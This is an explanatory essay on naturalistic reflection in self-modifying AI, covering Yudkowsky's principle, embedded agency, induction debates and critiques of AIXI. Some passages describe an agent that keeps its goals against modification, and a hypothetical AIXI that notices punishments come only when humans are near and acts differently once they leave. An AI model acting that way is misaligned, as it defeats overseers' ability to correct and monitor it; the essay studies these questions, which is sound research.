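# Naturalistic reflection: should a self-modifying AI treat its own hardware and reasoning as part of the world?

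## What the principle says and the problem it answers

Naturalistic reflection is reasoning about one's own hardware and thinking with the same methods one applies to the rest of the world. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed it as a design principle for artificial intelligence: an AI able to rewrite its own program should need no special rules for itself. The principle sounds close to common sense, since a transistor obeys the same physics inside the AI as anywhere else. It is hard to apply because the standard mathematical models of rational action put the agent outside the world it acts on, and moving the agent inside is difficult. People who agree about the physics can also disagree about how far the principle extends.

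### A memory chip that fails in the heat

Suppose a program looks after the computers in a laboratory. One machine has started to return wrong results on warm afternoons, and the program suspects a memory chip. A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the machine refreshes it at short intervals, and a cell that leaks too quickly loses its bit before the next refresh. In tests on 368 low-power chips, *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) found that these failures increased roughly tenfold for every 10°C rise in temperature.

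Heat is only one possible cause of memory errors. Particle strikes can flip bits at random, some cells switch unpredictably between holding their charge well and holding it badly, and error rates go up after 10 to 18 months of use, as *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) notes. *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017) cites two studies of data centres that found no clear rise in memory errors with temperature. This may be because most machines run cool. *Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity* (2016) gives measurements from a busy server cluster whose memory never got above 34°C.

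So the program runs a test. It writes a known pattern to the chip, warms the chip, and reads the pattern back to check for errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program initially gives the heat fault a probability of 1 in 100, and that a faulty chip would show an error in half of all hot runs and a sound chip in 1 in 100. Each hot run with an error multiplies the odds in favour of the fault by 50. After three such runs in a row, the odds have gone from 99 to 1 against to about 1,260 to 1 in favour, and the program orders a new chip.

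If the same chip is in the machine that runs the program, the physics is unchanged and the same test would still settle the question, but the program has to run it more carefully. A match proves little if the program's copy of the test pattern is stored in the suspect chip. Real memory testers have dealt with this problem for decades. memtest86's *README.build process* explains that the tester moves itself to another part of memory so that it can check the part it was running from. The program must also assess how far to trust any calculations it did while the chip was hot, including those in its diagnosis, and allow for the fact that its own long calculations warm the machine. It doesn't need a new theory of chips to do this, but it must be able to consider the possibility that the faulty chip is the one it is running on.

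Suppose the program cannot consider faults in its own hardware because its designers gave it hypotheses only about laboratory machines, thermometers, cables and staff. It then gives zero probability to a fault in its own chip, and multiplying zero by 50 three times still gives zero. When its stored temperature records change between morning and afternoon, it spreads its belief over the explanations it does have. It might suspect a broken sensor, replace it, and then, when the discrepancies continue, suspect that someone is altering the files. Each step is a correct inference from the available options, but more data only makes the program surer of something false. It might notice that its records go wrong on hot days, and even learn to predict this, but it would have no reason to cool its own machine unless it had found by trial and error that this helps.

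### The 2008 statement and where it came from

Yudkowsky stated the principle in a 2008 blog post, *My Kind of Reflection*. He wrote that a naturalistic approach to reflection means treating the transistors inside an AI "just as if they were transistors found in the environment".

Most of the post is about justification, and it could be mistaken for a contribution to an old puzzle in philosophy. Induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, has worked so far. It is unclear whether that is a reason to expect it to keep working, because inferring future success from past success is itself induction. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky had concluded that it is acceptable to use induction to judge induction, and to use Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to judge Occam's razor.

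Yudkowsky was thinking about an engineering problem. An AI that improves itself by editing its source code will eventually reach the code that performs induction and have to decide whether to keep, change or remove it. If its designers have built in the doctrine that nothing can justify induction, the AI might remove the code, which is presumably not what they wanted. They could instead forbid it to use induction while reviewing that code, but then it would make its most consequential edit without its best tool. Yudkowsky suspected that a correctly built AI would do nothing special at this point. It would treat how well its version of Occam's razor works as what he called an ordinary question, "or at least an ordinary very deep question", and would use Occam's razor in answering it.

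The post also contains a larger qualification. Yudkowsky held that a loop of justification in which a method of reasoning examines itself differs from a circular argument, where a claim serves as its own premise. He admitted that he had not worked out the exact difference and said he was still trying to build his theory of reflection. In 2008 the principle was a design maxim supported by an argument (broadly, that a reasoner should use everything it has), with no algorithm or theorem.

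The idea was already seven years old, having appeared in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design for an AI whose actions would benefit people. Yudkowsky's worry there was about goals, since an AI with access to its own code might edit out its benevolence. Many proposals relied on protected code that the AI could not override, but Yudkowsky thought this hopeless. "Code has no privileged status", he wrote, and a line of code is only evidence that some programmer thought the AI ought to have that line. Writing a craving for ice cream into the source of an AI that saw its code this way would work no better than typing the suggestion at the keyboard.

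Two other passages in the 2001 text come closer to the later principle. In the first, Yudkowsky argued that if a young AI would accept its programmers' estimate of how far to trust another new, untested AI, it should accept the same estimate about itself, because it has no reason to judge itself more leniently. The second takes what he called the physicalist perspective and describes the AI's whole state of mind as the end of a chain of causes that runs back through the programmers' keystrokes to the Big Bang. A bit flipped by radiation is another cause in that chain, which nobody intended, and the AI should attach no meaning to it.

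In the mailing-list post *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) proposed that an AI should check its own code against an explicit model of how it works. The model would include some probability of error in the transistors and in the chip's specification, and a single flipped bit should not be enough to destroy the system. He expected near-certainty about the transistors and hoped for something like 90% on the harder question of whether the design matched what its programmers had meant. This scheme can easily account for the hot chip, but it is harder to apply to the reasoning that does the checking, which the 2008 post took up.

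### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The rest of the debate uses a few terms. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it observes and acts on. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to the ways the world might be before it has seen any evidence. Its hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds to which it can give a nonzero probability, and the program that blamed the sensor had a gap in its hypothesis class. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. The textbook agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

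*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the two ways of placing an agent. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he controls by pressing buttons and sees as pixels on a screen. He is clever enough to hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain because it is not in the game. Alexei is separated from the game by what writers on the subject call a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from body. This is a fixed line in a formal model between agent and environment, which only observations and actions can cross. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is separated from its environment in the same way.

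Emmy has no such line. She is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she reasons about and tries to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four consequences. She has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can reason about and improve herself. And she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Any program that actually runs is in Emmy's position, whatever its designers assumed. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a computable version of Hutter's agent would be a physical object, and that its surroundings could affect it in ways it never observes. For example, a warm afternoon in the laboratory might slightly affect its hardware.

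An agent self-modifies when it changes its own code, goals or hardware, or builds a successor to replace itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formalizes this. In the standard model, an action affects only the environment. In the paper's model, each action has a second part, which selects the agent's policy (the rule it will use to choose its next action) or, in another version, its utility function from then on. An agent that never modifies itself is one whose policy always selects itself again. The model deliberately exaggerates by letting the agent make any change to itself at any time. It also treats self-modification as a separate part of the action, whereas the hot chip alters the program without the program selecting anything.

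What counts as a change to oneself also depends on where one draws the line around the self. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes three systems: a neural network, the network together with the procedure that trains it, and the whole automated pipeline around them both. A claim that "the system" modified itself is incomplete unless it specifies which one. If the laboratory program asks a technician to fit a better fan, whether it has modified itself or only sent a message depends on how broadly the system is defined. Anyone who wants special rules for self-modification therefore has to say where they start to apply.

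### Three claims in one principle

The principle bundles together three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Facts about one's own hardware are ordinary facts.
2. The reliability of one's own reasoning is an ordinary question.
3. One's own decisions are ordinary events.

This report separates the claims because an argument can be good for one and bad for another. Yudkowsky does not separate them, and neither does any of the works named so far.

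The hardware claim is the easiest to accept. The chip loses bits at 85°C whether or not it is running the program, and a program that cannot represent this will misinterpret its evidence. Accepting the claim still leaves open how to build a model of the world that includes the machine running the model.

The claim about reasoning is more demanding, because the program has to test its reasoning with that same reasoning. A program that doubts its chip can let the chip cool, or move elsewhere in memory as memtest86 does, and then repeat the calculation. A program that doubts how it weighs evidence has no independent method to check it with. If it reasons by formal proof, Löb's theorem also limits how far it can use its proof system to show that the system's own proofs are trustworthy. The 2008 post moves from transistors to Occam's razor within a few lines, as if one attitude covered both. Perhaps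 it does, but the transistor example doesn't establish that.

A complete forecast of the chip's temperature also has to include a forecast of the program's own decisions, because whether it starts a heavy calculation this afternoon affects how hot the chip will get. Demski and Garrabrant write that the action Emmy chooses is just another fact about her environment. They add that this is awkward, because she will take only one action, and it is unclear what it means for her to choose it as better than alternatives that never happen. The 2008 post does not explicitly claim that a program's choice is a fact about its environment. The closest earlier idea is the 2001 description of a mind as the end of a chain of causes, which leaves no obvious room for a decision outside the chain.

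Three rival views dispute different parts of the principle. The first holds that an agent can keep modelling the world from outside and still learn what it needs to know about its body. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* argued for this with the example of an agent spread over several machines, which could find out by experiment that losing a machine leaves it unable to observe or act in that place. The second view gives a program separate formal rules for rewriting itself, such as requiring a proof before any change to its code. The third holds that the safest machine leaves itself out of its plans, so that it never tries to arrange its own hardware or future.

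## The case for studying one's own reasoning like anything else

Yudkowsky argues against exempting a few basic methods of reasoning from examination, which is tempting because a reasoner has no independent way to check how it weighs evidence. His argument bears mainly on the claim that the reliability of one's own reasoning is an ordinary question.

### Using induction to judge induction

The fullest version of the argument is in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, the essay to which *My Kind of Reflection* was a sequel. It begins by asking for the reason behind a belief, then the reason behind that reason. We expect the Sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of mornings. We treat those mornings as a guide to tomorrow because the simplest explanation of them is a set of physical laws that don't change. We favour simple explanations because they have usually turned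 out well, which again uses the past as a guide to the future. Anyone who keeps giving reasons must go on forever, stop at an assumption, or argue in a circle.

Yudkowsky accepts the loop because the questions in it have informative answers. We can ask how often this version of Occam's razor has picked the right explanation, and whether the universe looks like a place where it would work. People can examine their own brains in the same way, and no assumption is exempt. Natural selection shaped human brains for life on the savanna, which is a specific reason to distrust them on mathematics. It would also have quickly removed brains that expected things to become rarer the more often they happened, which is a reason to trust the surviving kind somewhat.

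Yudkowsky argues that an agent examining its own reasoning should use the same methods it is examining. He appeals to the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes, who taught that a calculation should use all the available information. Jaynes had to clear up paradoxes that others created by using different information at different points in their calculations. If an agent has found that induction works, it should use that information too when it reviews its induction code.

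*My Kind of Reflection* argues that the loop can help answer whether induction works, but not why it works. An AI that has to put a probability on its next observation is in effect asking whether induction works, and a long record of success is evidence that it does. Nobody knows why the universe is regular enough for induction to work, and "because induction works" doesn't explain it. So the loop can give an agent a probability that a method will keep doing well, but it doesn't supply a foundation for science.

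The argument also needs a way to tell an acceptable circular argument from a worthless one. Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it: everything on this sheet is true, and a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sentences support each other but are worthless, because nothing about helium influenced what was written. A brain that evolved among predators and weather does have a causal connection with the things it has beliefs about. A circular argument therefore passes the test if there is a plausible causal account of how the beliefs came to match the facts. But the mind applying this test is the same one whose reliability is in question, so the test narrows the gap Yudkowsky admitted to in his theory without closing it.

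An AI did not evolve, so it needs its own version of the causal account. If its designers tried many learning programs and kept the ones that predicted well, its account is much like a human's. If they chose its prior because it looked elegant, the account is weaker.

### Two prediction modules

Suppose the program that looks after the laboratory's computers contains a module that forecasts whether each machine will overheat in the next hour, and a programmer offers the program a replacement. The program has a log of 1,000 forecasts and their outcomes. It runs the replacement on the same 1,000 cases, which the programmer did not use to build it, and scores both modules. For each forecast, a module's penalty is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is 0 bits if the module was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave even odds, and 2 bits if it gave one chance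 in four. The present module averages 0.50 bits and the replacement 0.45 (the figures are invented).

The gap per forecast is small, roughly the difference between giving the true outcome a probability of 71% and 73%. Over 1,000 forecasts it adds up to 50 bits, so the replacement assigned the whole run of outcomes 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as much probability as the original did.

That ratio would be the right measure of the evidence if one of the two modules had to be exactly correct, but probably neither is. A more careful program would also measure how much the gap varies from case to case. With a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, luck would typically move the total by about 16 bits, so a lead of 50 is hard to attribute to luck. With a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, luck would typically move it by about 47, so the program should collect more cases. It should also discount the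 lead if the programmer tried hundreds of candidates on this log and submitted only the best one.

The program would reason the same way if it were choosing between two weather services. That it currently uses one of the modules is no reason to prefer that one. Using the last 1,000 forecasts to judge how the modules will do on the next 1,000 is itself induction, and the program may rely on its present module to do it. Here the program's old way of predicting helps it conclude that it should replace that way of predicting, so examining its own reasoning doesn't have to lead it to approve of that reasoning. If it had to suspend induction while reviewing its forecasting code, it would learn nothing from the log and could only keep the old module by default or choose at random.

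### An agent that expects reversals

An agent that expects past patterns to reverse would use the same log to justify keeping its current module. The replacement has done better so far, so the agent concludes that it will do worse from now on. The agent's method of reasoning also has a terrible record, so by the same logic it expects the method to work well in future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* traces this objection to Wesley Salmon in 1963. Yudkowsky knew it too. In his essay, imaginary beings defend their useless priors with the words "Because it's never worked for us before!"

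The rules of probability do not exclude such an agent. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn and gets three red and six white. If every proportion of red was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next ball is red is 4 in 11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour and the drawn balls stay out, the chance is 7 in 11, because most of the balls left are red, so it is correct to expect red after drawing mostly white. An agent that was certain from the start that sunrises worked like draws from this second urn would grow less confident of the next one every morning while following the rules of probability perfectly.

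Philosophers call an argument premise-circular when its conclusion appears among its premises, and rule-circular when it uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. "Induction has worked, so it will work" is rule-circular. James Van Cleve argued in 1984 that such circles can be harmless. If induction is reliable, a person can use it to form justified beliefs without first showing that it is reliable, and one of those beliefs can be that induction is reliable. David Papineau, who also defended rule-circular arguments, granted that the argument for induction would not persuade a sceptic or someone who expects past patterns to reverse. He wrote that it was "not supposed to do very much". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders value it as a way to check that the beliefs people already hold are consistent.

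Van Cleve's defence is less reassuring to someone building an agent than to someone who already reasons fairly well, because it makes justification depend on whether the method is actually reliable. Two agents with opposite methods, each satisfied with its own, cannot settle between themselves whose method is reliable.

Paul Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, faced the same difficulty over modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". Any argument for the rule seems to use it. But if such rule-circular arguments are always acceptable, they can justify absurd rules too. One example is the rule "from any statement, infer that all snow is white". If we assume a statement P, the rule lets us infer that all snow is white. We can then conclude that if P is true, all snow is white, so the rule appears sound. Boghossian accepts a rule-circular argument only when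 the rule helps to fix the meaning of the words in it, as modus ponens does for "if". Someone with no disposition to reason by modus ponens could not even ask whether it was valid. He adds that a person can have a good reason for a belief and still be unable to persuade a sceptic with it.

The remedy does not cover induction, because Boghossian's rules cannot lead from truth to falsehood and induction sometimes does. P. F. Strawson had made a related argument in 1952. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, he held that proportioning belief to evidence, and so reasoning inductively, is part of what people mean by "rational". That may well be true of the English word, but a machine that expects past patterns to reverse could accept that it wasn't rational in this sense and keep reasoning the same way.

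Others before Yudkowsky tried to do without a foundation outside science. John Stuart Mill thought that successful inductions support the claim that nature is uniform, and that this claim in turn strengthens each induction. W. V. Quine treated the theory of knowledge as part of natural science, and held that even logic is justified by belonging to the overall theory that best fits experience. Boghossian objects that comparing such theories requires logic, so a ban on circular arguments would rule out Quine's account too.

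One reader compared Yudkowsky's view to the pan-critical rationalism of W. W. Bartley, a follower of Karl Popper. Bartley wanted rationalists to hold every belief open to criticism, including pan-critical rationalism itself, and to stop trying to justify their beliefs. Yudkowsky also exempts nothing from criticism, but he still asks for justifications, and he expects an AI that examines its own reasoning to improve its code.

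### When a track record counts

The test of the two modules differs from the crooked loops partly in who keeps the records. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's case of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. When she sees the gauge read "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that it is reliable. The gauge is in fact excellent, but it is hard to believe that she has learned this, since no reading could have counted against it.

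The laboratory program would make Roxanne's mistake if its forecasting module also filled in the column for what happened. In the example, temperature sensors fill in that column, so the module can fail the test. This protection is limited, because the program still relies on its sensors, memory and arithmetic, and can check each only with help from the others. William Alston argued that people are in the same position, since nobody can show that perception or memory is reliable without relying on it at some point.

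Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, defends, with qualifications, the view that consulting a doubtful source about its own reliability is no more improper than consulting it about anything else. If that is right, self-assessment poses no special problem, and a program unsure of its memory should be as wary of its records of machine temperatures as of its records of its own past errors.

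### Methods that rate themselves highest

An agent could also use its method to estimate that method's own accuracy, instead of checking the record. David Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, called an inductive method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Lewis imagines a consumer magazine that reviews consumer magazines and rates a competitor above itself. A reader who trusted it would switch to the competitor. So a method has to be immodest to deserve lasting trust, but immodesty is far from enough. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who saw the answer "Yes" when she looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable.

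To find out how many methods the requirement rules out, Lewis applied it to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and s observations have included sᵢ of kind i. A method in this family assigns probability (sᵢ + λ/k)/(s + λ) to the next observation being of kind i. The parameter λ acts like a number of imaginary earlier observations spread evenly over the kinds, so a method with a larger λ learns more slowly. Using a measure of accuracy based on squared error, Lewis concluded that exactly one value of λ is immodest on any given sample.

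When the sample is empty or all of one kind, that value is 0. If the only raven observed so far is black, a method with λ = 0 assigns probability 1 to the next one being black. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, and he preferred to give up the measure of accuracy rather than the demand for immodesty. If the measure leaves out errors in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out, every λ is immodest, so the demand eliminates none of them.

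The scoring in bits from the module example has the same feature. Suppose one module puts the chance of overheating at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.6. If the chance is 0.8, the first module's expected loss is 0.72 bits and the second's is 0.85. If the chance is 0.6, the first module's expected loss is 1.12 bits and the second's is 0.97. Each module has the lower expected loss by its own estimate, and this holds for any two different probabilities, so the program has to score them against what actually happened to find out which does better.

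The program in the example could change modules because the module was only one part of it, and the rest of the program allowed for the possibility that the module was badly made. Suppose instead that the module's probabilities were all the program's beliefs and already took the log into account. The program would then estimate that no rival with the same information would predict better. It might have reason to make a faster copy of itself, but it would find no reason to change its predictions.

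### Reading oneself as an instrument

If reasoning is one more process in the world, an agent should presumably be able to treat its own conclusions like thermometer readings. Roger White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should do this and sees a difficulty. When two thermometers disagree, an onlooker has no reason to trust one over the other without prior grounds for thinking it more accurate. By the same standard, people could not reasonably trust their own convictions over someone else's without prior reason to think themselves more likely to be right.

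White suggests on probabilistic grounds that this is less bad than it seems. Roush (2009) argues in *Second guessing* that one can treat both parties to a disagreement as thermometers without giving them equal weight. The worry seems milder still for a program with a good log, because it has the prior grounds that White's onlooker lacks. Such a program would give its own modules no extra credit for being its own, which looks like an advantage.

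If an instrument gives the right answer with probability r, whichever answer that is, and one's prior probability for a statement is p, then a reading in favour of the statement changes that probability to pr/(pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)). If p is 0.5 and r is 0.9, the result is 0.9. If one then learns that the instrument is no better than a coin flip, so that r is 0.5, the probability returns to p.

*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (Schoenfield, 2025) applies this approach to a pilot who starts out 0.5 confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. After reading her dials and reasoning about them, she becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, which makes pilots no better than chance at this sort of reasoning while everything seems normal to them. Many philosophers think she should return to 0.5. The laboratory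 program is in much the same position when it learns that its chip was overheating during a calculation.

Schoenfield shows that the formula breaks down if the pilot doubts what the dials make it rational to believe. To treat her judgement that the dials support Los Angeles as a reading, she has to start out undecided about whether they do. But then the dials alone leave her at 0.5, and only the dials together with the fact of her judgement support anything. Once she notices this, she can no longer judge that the dials alone support Los Angeles, so she has no reading to use. Schoenfield suggests that the pilot should instead start from her snap opinion and treat the verdict of her more careful reasoning as the reading, without asking what is rational to believe.

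Engineers can accept that because they want to know how often a process gives the right answer, and an agent can study its own reasoning for this purpose as it would an instrument. A problem arises when the agent doubts its standards of evidence and hopes to infer the correct ones from its own judgements.

### What self-examination leaves alone

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would choose not to change how it reasons or decides, given the chance. Yudkowsky expected an AI that pursued its goals and edited its own code to become reflectively consistent as a side effect, because it would keep making changes that looked like improvements until none were left. He did not count this as evidence that the AI had got anything right. Five maps of a city may agree because they are all accurate, but they would also agree if one were imaginary and the other four were copies of it.

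An AI that is getting better at understanding the world and at improving itself should lose some errors without anyone targeting them. Human brains find the god Thor a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. People who kept looking for simple explanations eventually found that the equations are simpler in the information-theoretic sense, and they revised their idea of simplicity to match. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives some AI equivalents, including a program that has trouble with general relativity and one that crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin.

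Yudkowsky uses the title of that page for any feature of an AI that could be designed in several ways, where an AI built in any of those ways would want to stay as it is. Goals are the standard example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and doesn't want them. An AI that wants only paperclips would refuse a pill for kindness for the same reason. Yudkowsky thinks that priors and some decision theories, the rules by which agents choose, persist in the same way.

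Priors matter most for the argument from induction, because the agent that expects reversals has a bad prior. A Bayesian agent wants its successors to have its own prior, updated on the evidence so far. As a result, they can inherit faults such as a vulnerability to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for an agent's money and promises a reward so large that it outweighs any doubt about the promise. An agent whose prior and goals lead it to pay cannot recognize paying as a mistake, and it could learn a great deal of physics without changing its mind.

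The argument works for an agent that starts out roughly right. It assumes the agent has a prior under which past regularities tend to continue, records that did not come from the method being tested, and enough sound machinery to check the method against those records. A rule shielding such an agent's reasoning code from ordinary scrutiny would only hide evidence. Without these things, an agent may examine itself carefully and still approve of flawed reasoning.

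Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's page that such faults will not fix themselves, but he questioned whether designers must find the right settings in advance. They could instead build a system that wants to defer to human judgement, or to what people would conclude after reflection, and that treats its own prior and decision theory as provisional. Designers will already need ways to make an AI defer to people about values, and Christiano thought the same techniques would work for priors.

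A reply in the longer exchange on Arbital, the website that hosted the page, expressed doubt that this solves the problem. A system that learns to predict what people would approve of might reduce their approval to a compact formula that fits every training case but fails on one like Pascal's mugging before anyone can step in. Deference also requires being able to learn from what people say. If the agent that expects reversals wanted to defer to its programmers, it would take each correction as a sign that they were about to want the opposite.

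## The case for an agent that models the world from outside

The laboratory program that kept attributing errors to its sensors had no hypotheses about the chip it ran on. One remedy is to place the program inside its own model of the world. Another is to leave it outside the model and give it every hypothesis a computer can represent. Some of those hypotheses include a processor that causes commands to go wrong when it overheats, and an agent with enough data should find them. AIXI is the most idealized mathematical form of this second remedy, so the debate about outside models has mostly been about AIXI.

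### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

AIXI makes its predictions by Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The predictor sees a string of bits, x, and must give probabilities for the next bit. It considers every program that a fixed universal computer can run, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. The probability of x is the total weight of all the programs p whose output begins with x:

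M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The probability that the next bit is b is then M(xb)/M(x).

Suppose only three programs match the data so far. One is 10 bits long and will print 0 next. Another is 13 bits long and will print 1. The third, also 13 bits long, has entered an endless loop and will never print again. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 0.8 and 1 a probability of 0.1. The remaining 0.1 belongs to the program that has stopped printing. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so the predictor cannot discard them all, and its probabilities add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

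The method is appealing because its total error is bounded. If a program of ℓ bits generates the data, that program's weight alone keeps M(x) at or above 2^(−ℓ). The predictor's total penalty, scored in bits as it was for the two forecasting modules, therefore never exceeds ℓ, however long the data run on. If the program is 1,000 bits long, for example, the total penalty is at most 1,000 bits. The predictions also converge on the true probabilities when the data come from a computable random source. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) recounts this result, which is from Solomonoff (1978).

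Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds actions and rewards. In each cycle t the agent sends an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. A hypothesis is now a program that reads the actions and prints the percepts. The probability of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers the programs p that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ. The agent looks ahead to a horizon m and picks

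aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The maxima over the actions aₜ to aₘ alternate with the sums over the percepts eₜ to eₘ. The agent averages the total reward of the possible futures, weighted by their probability, and takes the best action at each step. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly.

The double bar in the formula marks the Cartesian boundary. Actions cross it in one direction and percepts in the other. Soares compares the arrangement to a wall with two slits, one for sensory information and one for motor signals. The row of maxima also reflects the boundary. Each maximum represents a later choice, and the agent makes all these choices by the same rule and with its memory intact, whatever the program p has done to the laboratory by then.

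### Learning about a body by watching it

A LessWrong commenter who had discussed the matter with Hutter summarized Hutter's view that an agent forms a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as people writing a note can see the words and their own hand. AIXI doesn't have to predict its own actions, but it must predict what the camera will show after them, so it ends up with a model of its hardware. The commenter allowed one possible exception, the part of the hardware that produces and stores the actions, which in the laboratory program's case is the hot chip.

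Another commenter proposed an experiment that would work even in that case. Suppose AIXI finds a large computer whose outputs always match its own. It could make a trivial change to the computer when little was at stake, then check whether events matched the computer's output or its own. If they matched the computer's, AIXI would have good evidence that it acts only through this machine, and so a reason to look after it.

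The fullest defence came from one of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on essays by Rob Bensinger, a critic of AIXI. This specialist imagined AIXI running on a fantastic chip inside a robot with sensors, limbs and a radio receiver for rewards. If something interfered with the robot from cycle 718 onwards, so that choosing action 1 had the effect of action 2, the specialist argued that AIXI would simply be facing another environment. It would think that it had moved its left arm, see the right arm move, and learn the new rule. AIXI's hypotheses already include any change to sensors or limbs that a computer could describe, and any other change would defeat a computable agent too.

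The same approach works for many of the effects of a hot chip. Suppose that above 85°C, a command to shut down rack 3 comes out as a command to shut down rack 4. AIXI can learn that its commands do what it intends only while a certain processor is cool, which gives it a reason to run the fan even though it doesn't think of the processor as itself.

Another argument for the defence is that people also start out as dualists, intuitively taking the mind to be separate from the body, and many later learn otherwise. Even those who still believe in souls know that drugs, injuries and illness can change how a person thinks, and act accordingly. So a dualist starting point need not be fatal. I'd put some weight on this argument if the agent's dualism were like the human kind, but they differ in one respect.

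Evidence can change a child's belief that her mind is separate from her body. It cannot lead AIXI to give up the boundary between itself and its environment, because that boundary is built into every hypothesis AIXI can consider, and evidence only changes which of these it favours. AIXI may still come to act as though it had a body, which is enough for many purposes.

### The anvil

In Bensinger's best-known example, AIXI's owners have somehow built it on a machine with unlimited computing power, and they reward it for scientific discovery. It solves problems that no human can, so they let it design its own experiments. In one of these, it drops an anvil on its own head to test the effect.

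He used cases like this to make three charges against AIXI: it treats itself as immortal, it cares only about its inputs, and it cannot recognise the value of upgrading its own mind. On the first charge, he argued that AIXI considers what it might perceive after the anvil lands but never considers that it might perceive nothing. He thought that allowing programs that halt would not help, because an instruction to halt takes extra bits and nothing in the agent's experience so far would favour a program that contains one.

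The specialist saw no real difference between an end to observations and an endless run of the observation "black" with a fixed, low reward. AIXI gives some probability to every computable version of such a run. Like any learner, it may not know that anvils are dangerous before it has tried one, and knowing its own algorithm wouldn't help. A parent in the same discussion remarked that his children would have made this kind of mistake long ago if nobody had been watching them.

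Bensinger's point about length is also weaker than it looks. A program could simulate the laboratory and print a frame whenever the simulated camera delivers one. After the simulated anvil crushed the camera, the program would keep simulating but never print again, with no need for an instruction to halt. A program that made an exception for the camera and kept printing frames would need extra bits.

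The specialist proposed teaching AIXI to favour the right program in time. Adults use punishments and occasional deception to keep children from danger, and trainers could give AIXI a very low reward whenever it approached something harmful. He conceded that this might be very hard to keep up over long periods. Bensinger thought that AIXI would see through the training. It might notice that it was punished only when a human hand was near the button, and go to the cliff edge once the humans had left. Or it might suspect that there was a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, which small punishments at the top would not rule out.

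A commenter suggested that an agent spread over several machines could learn from losing one of them, but it would still have to extend the lesson to losing them all. Bensinger pointed out that some people believe partial brain damage impairs the mind but total destruction sets it free. He thought people mostly avoid such errors because they see themselves as one mind among many and have watched others die. AIXI can watch other robots fall under anvils, but without a bridge hypothesis it has no ready-made rule that links a crushed robot to the end of its own percepts.

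### Death as missing probability

The probability that goes missing from a semimeasure gives AIXI a way to represent death after all. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the absence of a next percept. An agent that receives no percept can take no further action, because its policy only maps completed histories to actions. The probability of dying after history h and action a is therefore

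L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where ν is the environment and the sum runs over all possible percepts e. In the example with three programs, this is the 0.1 that belonged to the program in a loop.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that it could never leave and that gave a reward of 0 forever. This supports the specialist's claim that an end to observations is equivalent to an endless blank, provided that the blank gives a reward of 0. It also means that lowering every reward by the same amount can make the agent seek death. Suppose that staying alive gives a reward of 0.4 per cycle. The agent avoids certain death, which gives 0. Now subtract 1 from every reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning this changes nothing, because it lowers every option equally. Here, staying alive gives −0.6 per cycle but death still gives 0, so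 the agent chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards range from 0 to 1 and seeks death when rewards are negative.

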